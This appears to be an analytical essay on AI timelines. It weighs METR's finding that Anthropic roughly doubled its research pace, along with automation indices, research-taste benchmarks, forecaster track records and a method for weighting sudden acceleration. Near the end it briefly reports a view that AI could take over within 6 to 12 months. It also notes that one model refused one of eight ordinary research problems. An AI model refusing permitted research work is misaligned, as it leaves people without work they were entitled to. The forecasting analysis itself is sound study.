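METR also looked for anything that might stop progress in the next 12 months, including limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data. It found no significant bottleneck but has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information.

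### What Anthropic removed, and the replies

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing evidence, which they did. It acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Even with all the evidence, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

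Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report in the following weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed.

Anthropic may have had an interest in the result. It was preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest stock offering ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and investors may like to hear that a company's progress has doubled. But the share sale is only a weak reason to doubt the finding, because such news also invites regulation and the finding came from METR. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

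The assessment also bears on Anthropic's own safety rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

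### Has the pace kept rising?

Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the rate of progress had not kept climbing, partly because he read OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as flat. OpenAI's later figures weaken that part of his case, since its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. But his broader point fits the public data well. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen fairly steadily since 2024, by about 15 points a year.

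In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger thezvi says he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the view that the pace changed only once, with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October, and METR included them in its analysis. He concedes that someone looking only at released models could reach that view.

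The estimated speedup has risen with newer models. Anthropic estimated 1.5x or more in its late September report on Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7x in its report on Haiku 5.5, and METR got 1.9x with the latest internal models. Progress may still be speeding up, but the evidence for this depends heavily on a handful of models that outsiders cannot test. If Anthropic releases them, Epoch and others can measure them with the same tests they use for every other company's models.

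Naam's objection also raises the difference between a one-time speedup and continuing acceleration. A company that doubles its pace once and then stays there has sped up, but it isn't in a feedback loop that keeps increasing its pace. METR's main estimate compares one period with another, so it can show a speedup but not whether the pace is still rising. The evidence for a continuing rise is thinner, and consists mostly of the growing estimates above and METR's remark that some growth rates have recently increased.

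### Measures of automation

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude carries the work forward under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the level could be too high if they tend to overrate Claude's part.

Even an accurate figure for AI's share of the work would not directly give the speedup. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest as slowly as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. A doubling of Anthropic's pace must therefore come largely from AI helping with work that people still lead, which agrees with what staff told METR.

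OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Over half of its agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The agents succeeded on 35% of such tasks in October, so if they still needed help as often, they completed fewer than 18% alone.

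When a person sets a precise goal, AI can do far better. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to speed up a program that trains a small AI model as much as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

In another Anthropic experiment, Claude agents tried to improve how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong one could achieve. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

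### Judgement in choosing experiments

If AI can run any experiment that people specify, progress will depend more on choosing the right ones. Anthropic tested how well Claude chooses, using 129 moments from real research sessions that it deliberately picked because the researcher had chosen badly. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. These figures are more useful for comparing models with one another. They don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the test included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

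*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) presents a more demanding test, with eight unpublished AI research problems such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results but may not write code. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs each experiment on one Nvidia H100 chip. A model's score therefore depends mainly on its choice of experiments. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total.

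Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, with the same coding agent and no other AI help. For each problem, Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much chip time a model needed to match the best human attempt. If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2x. When the model's final score is lower than the expert's, they compare how much chip time each needed to reach the model's score.

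The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3x (95% interval 1.15x to 4.37x) and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of about 1.7x on the seven problems it did not refuse, but its interval extended below 1. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and about every 3 months afterwards.

By contrast, the models' final scores relative to the experts', ignoring chip time, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration. The two results are compatible because late in an attempt, a lot of extra chip time brings only a small improvement. Suppose doubling the chip time raises an expert's score by 10% of its final value. A model that is ahead by just 12% of that value throughout would reach the expert's final score in 17 hours instead of 40, a multiplier of 2.3x.

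Which measure matters more depends on what limits research. A company short of chips benefits from reaching the same result in half the time. The final scores matter more if progress requires results that people would not have reached at all. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the compute multiplier into the AI Futures Model as an illustration, the chance of an explosion driven by research taste alone rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The final scores show no acceleration, so using them would presumably have moved the forecast much less.

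All eight problems come with a score that the researcher can check quickly, and nobody had to decide whether the problems were worth solving. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that their test may overstate progress in research taste because the feedback is quick.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers meant for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models may do better. Still, the study checks whether experts on the question would accept the answer, which a numerical score doesn't measure.

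### Mathematics and biology

AI can also speed up other sciences, but it is often hard to tell how much of a reported discovery is correct, new and the work of the AI. This is easiest to check in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

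A Lean proof shows that a formal statement is true, but mathematicians still have to check whether the statement matches the claim in the manuscript, whether someone had already proved it, and whether it matters. If an expert needed 20 hours to assess each manuscript, all 722 would take about seven years of full-time work. AI has clearly made it faster to produce such proofs, but mathematics as a whole will speed up by less until people or trusted software can assess the proofs as fast as AI produces them.

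A case from biology is harder to judge. Anthropic said on 23 September that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). The finding could be entirely correct even if Claude contributed little. Until someone establishes what information Claude had beforehand, the case is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up biology.

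Biologists also have to wait for cells to grow and for patients to respond to treatment. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with two years of planning and analysis and eight of laboratory work and trials. If AI did all the planning and analysis instantly, the drug would still take eight years, a speedup of only 1.25x. AI could help more by choosing better candidates, since fewer trials would then fail. Chemists, materials scientists and robotics engineers face similar waits when simulations aren't accurate enough to replace physical tests, as do chip designers once a design goes to the factory.

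Mathematicians and programmers can often check an idea on a computer within minutes. AI experiments also run on computers, but a large one can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. AI can therefore speed up AI research more than drug development, which needs physical experiments, but probably less than work in which a computer can check each attempt almost at once.

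## What probability to give sudden acceleration

METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace matters most to a timeline if the pace keeps rising. A forecaster who isn't sure that it will can make one forecast that assumes sudden acceleration and another that assumes none, and then average them:

overall chance = *w* × chance with acceleration + (1 − *w*) × chance without it

Suppose Ruth gives AGI by the end of 2030 a 90% chance if progress suddenly accelerates and a 30% chance if it doesn't. If she thinks the probability of acceleration is 10%, her overall chance of AGI by then is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30% = 36%. Her overall chance rises to 50% if she thinks the probability of acceleration is one third, and to 60% if she thinks it is one half.

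We need her forecasts for other years to see how this changes her median. Say she gives 50% by 2028 and 97% by 2035 with acceleration. Without it, she gives 10% by 2028, 45% by 2035 and 58% by 2040.

| Weight on acceleration | AGI by 2028 | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2035 | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10% | 30% | 45% | late 2037 |
| 10% | 14% | 36% | 50% | end of 2035 |
| 20% | 18% | 42% | 55% | end of 2033 |
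| 33% | 23% | 50% | 62% | end of 2030 |
| 50% | 30% | 60% | 71% | early 2030 |

Raising the weight on acceleration from 10% to a third moves the median five years earlier but raises the chance of AGI by 2030 by only 14 percentage points. Raising it from a third to a half moves the median only about eight months earlier. The median shifts so much at low weights because Ruth's forecast without acceleration spreads its probability thinly over the 2030s. Two people whose medians are five years apart may therefore disagree mainly about whether acceleration has a 10% or a 33% chance.

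The other two probabilities need as much care as the weight. If Ruth thought accelerated research might still stall on tasks that require judgement, she might lower her 90% to 60%. With a weight of one half, her overall probability by 2030 would then be only 45%. Her 30% also has to exclude acceleration. If she got it by extending the trend of the past year, when AI was already speeding up research, she would be counting part of the acceleration twice.

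### What forecasters said in 2025

Very few surveys have asked for *w* directly. METR (2025) did so in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If it grew 10x a year over those six years, it grew a millionfold in total, and matching that in two years would require growth of 1,000x a year.

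| Condition | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites this study for the figures of 20%, 8% and 18%, the last of which is the superforecasters' median. Success on month-long projects would multiply the superforecasters' odds by about 2.5 but leave the experts' odds almost unchanged. The experts may have largely expected such success already. There were also only eight experts, so their median could have stayed the same by chance.

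Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to grow faster and saw improvements made after pre-training as the most likely source of acceleration. They disagreed much more about the consequences of acceleration. The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration would mean AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split. Many superforecasters would therefore reject Ruth's 90%, even if they agreed with her about the weight. METR also asked about extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year. For every such event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when the forecasts assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

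The survey had only eighteen participants, and their answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. The figures are also more than a year old. Anthropic's doubling is relative to its own pace in 2024 and 2025, whereas the survey question used the slower years before 2024 as its baseline. ECI scores have grown roughly 90% faster since April 2024. If Anthropic's earlier pace was typical of that growth, the company may now be progressing at nearly four times the pre-2024 rate. The comparison is rough because an ECI point need not equal a fixed gain in effective compute, and Anthropic is only one company. But the threshold is probably closer than the participants thought in 2025.

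A larger panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 23% chance to a "rapid progress" scenario, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. In that scenario, AI both compresses years of research into days or weeks and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Someone could expect the faster research without the novels, so 23% is not an estimate of *w*.

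### The AI Futures revision of November 2026

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the group's earliest, had given a 50% chance of one before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. In the new update, the group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028.

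Their argument starts from a 1.7x AI-driven speedup, which follows from METR's estimates that the pace has doubled and that AI's share is 80%. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model gave a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that 1.7x is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario. But in February 2026 the group had judged that progress was running at about two thirds of the scenario's pace, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Data centres and benchmarks accounted for much of that score. The group estimated that uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, as Second Thoughts pointed out. Either AI became far more useful to researchers within a few months, or at least one of these estimates is badly wrong.

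The group then used several methods to get from the 1.7x speedup, and from other data, to a date.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match 1.7x | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per ECI point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | sometime in 2027 |
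| Anthropic's automation figures, extended | late 2027 |
| Uplift reported by staff, growing exponentially | mid-2028 |

The research taste method is the most persuasive of these because it assumes no further acceleration. If AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments keeps improving at its recent rate, it reaches the required level in 2027. Davidson's model doesn't help in choosing *w*, because its forecast of superintelligence in about a year assumes that software improvements alone can cause an explosion, which is much of what a forecaster is trying to decide.

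The projected date for Claude to lead all or nearly all of Anthropic's research depends heavily on the curve used to extend the company's automation figures. If we count the share Claude led in February as 1%, a straight line through that and August's 26% reaches 100% in February 2028. An S-shaped curve through the same points reaches 99% around June 2027. Even at 100%, people would still be supervising the work, so the company might not be ready to do without them.

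The group filtered the AI Futures Model by keeping its existing parameter ranges and discarding every simulation in which AI's contribution in November 2026 did not match METR's estimate. The median date among the remaining simulations was February 2027. The dates became later when the group also required a speedup of 1.2x in May 2026, because most of the simulations that reached 1.7x by November were growing faster than a rise from 1.2x in May would require.

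Filtering works well if the model is basically right and only its parameters are uncertain. It is much less reliable after an observation that was very improbable under the model. If 4% of 10,000 simulations match the observation, the forecast depends on 400 simulations that matched only with unusual parameter values. If something the model leaves out caused the surprise, those 400 match by accident and may predict 2027 poorly. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in their model but could not reach strong conclusions.

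### Weak points in the revision

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic. Naam argues that much of the company's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, which would not bring the first AGI any closer. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speedup. METR is confident that training compute did not cause the speedup, but METR and the economists could both be right if Anthropic was spending more on staff, data or experiments. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* argues that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

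The 1.7x figure depends a good deal on which of METR's two estimates is used. The 1.4x in the table below is METR's result when it included other developers' models.

| Total speedup | Share due to AI | Speedup due to AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3x | 80% | 1.2x |
| 1.4x | 80% | 1.3x |
| 2x | 50% | 1.3x |
| 2x | 80% | 1.7x |
| 3x | 80% | 2.1x |

Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to thezvi. The first three rows would therefore have been close to what a well-informed forecaster already believed, and would have required little or no revision. Whether METR's report is a big surprise depends heavily on the 80% figure, which METR called a guess.

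It is also the number that outsiders can check least. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, according to 80,000 Hours. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. The hidden evidence could be weaker than METR believes. But METR's staff had not expected a marked acceleration, which is some reason to trust their conclusion more than the same conclusion from people who had predicted one.

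The short record is a bigger problem for the 2027 dates, because they depend on how quickly the speedup is growing. Suppose the speedup from AI was 1.2x in May 2026 and 1.7x in November 2026. If it keeps rising by 0.5 every six months, it will be 2.7x in November 2027. If the part above 1x keeps growing exponentially, it will be 9.6x. But if the May figure was really 1.4x, the same exponential method gives only 3.1x. Nobody can measure the speedup precisely enough to tell 1.2x from 1.4x.

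Agreement among the group's methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use Anthropic's data from the same few months. If Anthropic's staff and benchmark scores both overstate the company's progress, several of the methods will give dates that are too early.

These weaknesses justify a smaller revision than the group made, though still a substantial one. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless developers slowed down. He worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thinks people making large revisions now should have made many of them months ago, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already said how fast they were moving. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is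 more alarmed and, according to thezvi, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months if progress continues on its present course.

### Forecasts of later dates

Most of the published forecasts with much later dates were made before METR's report. The table gives the latest date found for each.

| Forecaster | When | Milestone | 50% date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | June 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
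| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | June 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a very demanding definition of AGI, and without the condition in the table, its experts give only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If they thought acceleration would raise that chance to 90%, they could give acceleration a probability of at most 22%, even if they thought AGI by 2039 was impossible without it.

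The dates for Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, come from its own list of questions on 26 July. In the spring, TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reported a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. In 2020, the median was about 50 years away.

Individual sceptics are harder to place in such a table because they often don't give a probability distribution. Andrej Karpathy's estimate that AGI is a decade away dates from October 2025, before he described how much coding agents had changed his own work. Naam wrote in November 2026 and knew of METR's findings, but he disputes the method of extrapolation and gives no date of his own. He finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstates the length of real research tasks AI can do by more than 100x. He points out that this gap is only about seven doublings if real-world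 ability grows exponentially. His case for a long delay therefore depends mainly on his claim that real-world ability grows much more slowly than benchmark scores.

### Who has been too slow and who too fast

Most of the 2025 forecasts about AI's abilities that can now be checked were too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own answers to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

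| Question | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
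| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, so the typical forecast missed by more than his did. The largest error was on famous unsolved problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving one. OpenAI announced a solution to such a problem in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet validated it. Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027.

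He traces his mistakes to two causes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the early part of an S-shaped curve, where going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as large an advance as going from 10% to 20%. Anyone can correct the second problem, but forecasters now face the first one again, because they cannot tell whether the pace since October 2025 will last.

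In the Institute's June survey, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, while superforecasters expected this by 2028 and the public by 2037 (Forecasting Research Institute). The experts' date is probably some years late. Naam's comparisons of benchmark projections with company data imply that the latest models already have horizons of about 6 to 9 hours on METR's scale, though METR has not confirmed this with direct measurements.

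Other track records give more support to cautious forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found one clear failure among the benchmarks it checked, a cybersecurity test on which the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some forecasters had not extended the existing trend, and others thought that companies would hesitate to publish high scores. Six years after an earlier survey of 352 AI researchers, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their predictions for 32 milestones with events and judged that, overall, they had got the speed of progress about right.

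Bold public predictions, by contrast, have mostly expected progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven of them. Five had been settled by September, and only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that it would soon write 90% of code. The site picks the loudest predictions, so its results are weak evidence about careful forecasters. Amodei's miss fits Todd's rule, since Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026.

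*AI 2027* has done better than most forecasts. Todd estimates that events have moved at 70–90% of the speed it described. Its scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year that month.

### From short questions to long ones

A forecaster's good record on questions about the next year or two is only moderate evidence that they can accurately predict a date in the 2040s. Most superforecasters qualified by finishing near the top of a tournament on world politics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they stayed accurate for several years, but on the same kind of question. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which covers a 2022 tournament, notes that nobody had tested their accuracy over such long periods.

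Their long-range forecasts have also moved a lot. In that tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and a 20.5% chance that he would by 2050. The Institute's 2026 figures imply a chance of about 40% by 2047. The two questions define AGI differently, but a doubling in four years suggests the earlier forecast was not very stable.

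Recent misses should count against the late dates, but the miss on each benchmark shouldn't count as separate evidence. The questions Todd scored all came due in the same short period, and many of the errors arose because the faster pace after 2024 continued. A forecaster who missed five questions may therefore have made only one underlying mistake. The timing of the scoring also favours people who expect fast progress, because events in 2026 can refute a claim that AI won't do something by then but can't refute a prediction for 2027.

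As a crude correction, if the experts' only mistake was to assume half the true rate of progress, halving the remaining wait would move their median from 2050 to about 2038. That is probably too large a correction for such a demanding definition of AGI. Most forecasters expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. Their benchmark errors are better evidence that their dates are too late for the automated coder than for AI that can outperform professionals in every office job.

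### Choosing a weight

The 2025 survey offers a reasonable starting probability. Suppose Ruth begins with a 15% chance, between the two groups' medians, of a threefold acceleration early enough to affect 2030. She thinks METR would have had a 50% chance of finding a large, mostly AI-driven speedup by now if such an acceleration were coming, and a 15% chance if it weren't. If she fully trusted the finding, her probability would rise to 37%.

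She doesn't fully trust it, because it covers one company and the public can't see most of the evidence. If she gives it a 70% chance of being right, her probability under Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence is about 29%. If she also sees a one in five chance that governments or companies will prevent an acceleration that would otherwise happen, her probability falls to 23%.

A 20–40% weight on sudden acceleration seems most reasonable on present evidence. With Ruth's other numbers, that gives a 42–54% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. Someone who gives more credit to METR's access, or who thinks the 2025 survey was too sceptical from the start, could reasonably raise the weight to 50%, while someone who thinks Anthropic was mainly catching up could stay near 15%.

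This range includes the one-third weight at which her median passes 2030, so small disagreements about METR's report can move the median by years. Her chance of AGI by 2030 changes less, which makes it more useful for planning. If another outside assessment found a similar AI-driven speedup at OpenAI or Google, she should raise the weight well above a third. If independent tests showed Anthropic's unreleased models back on the old trend, or if the speedup stayed near 1.7x through mid-2027, she should lower it toward her starting 15%.
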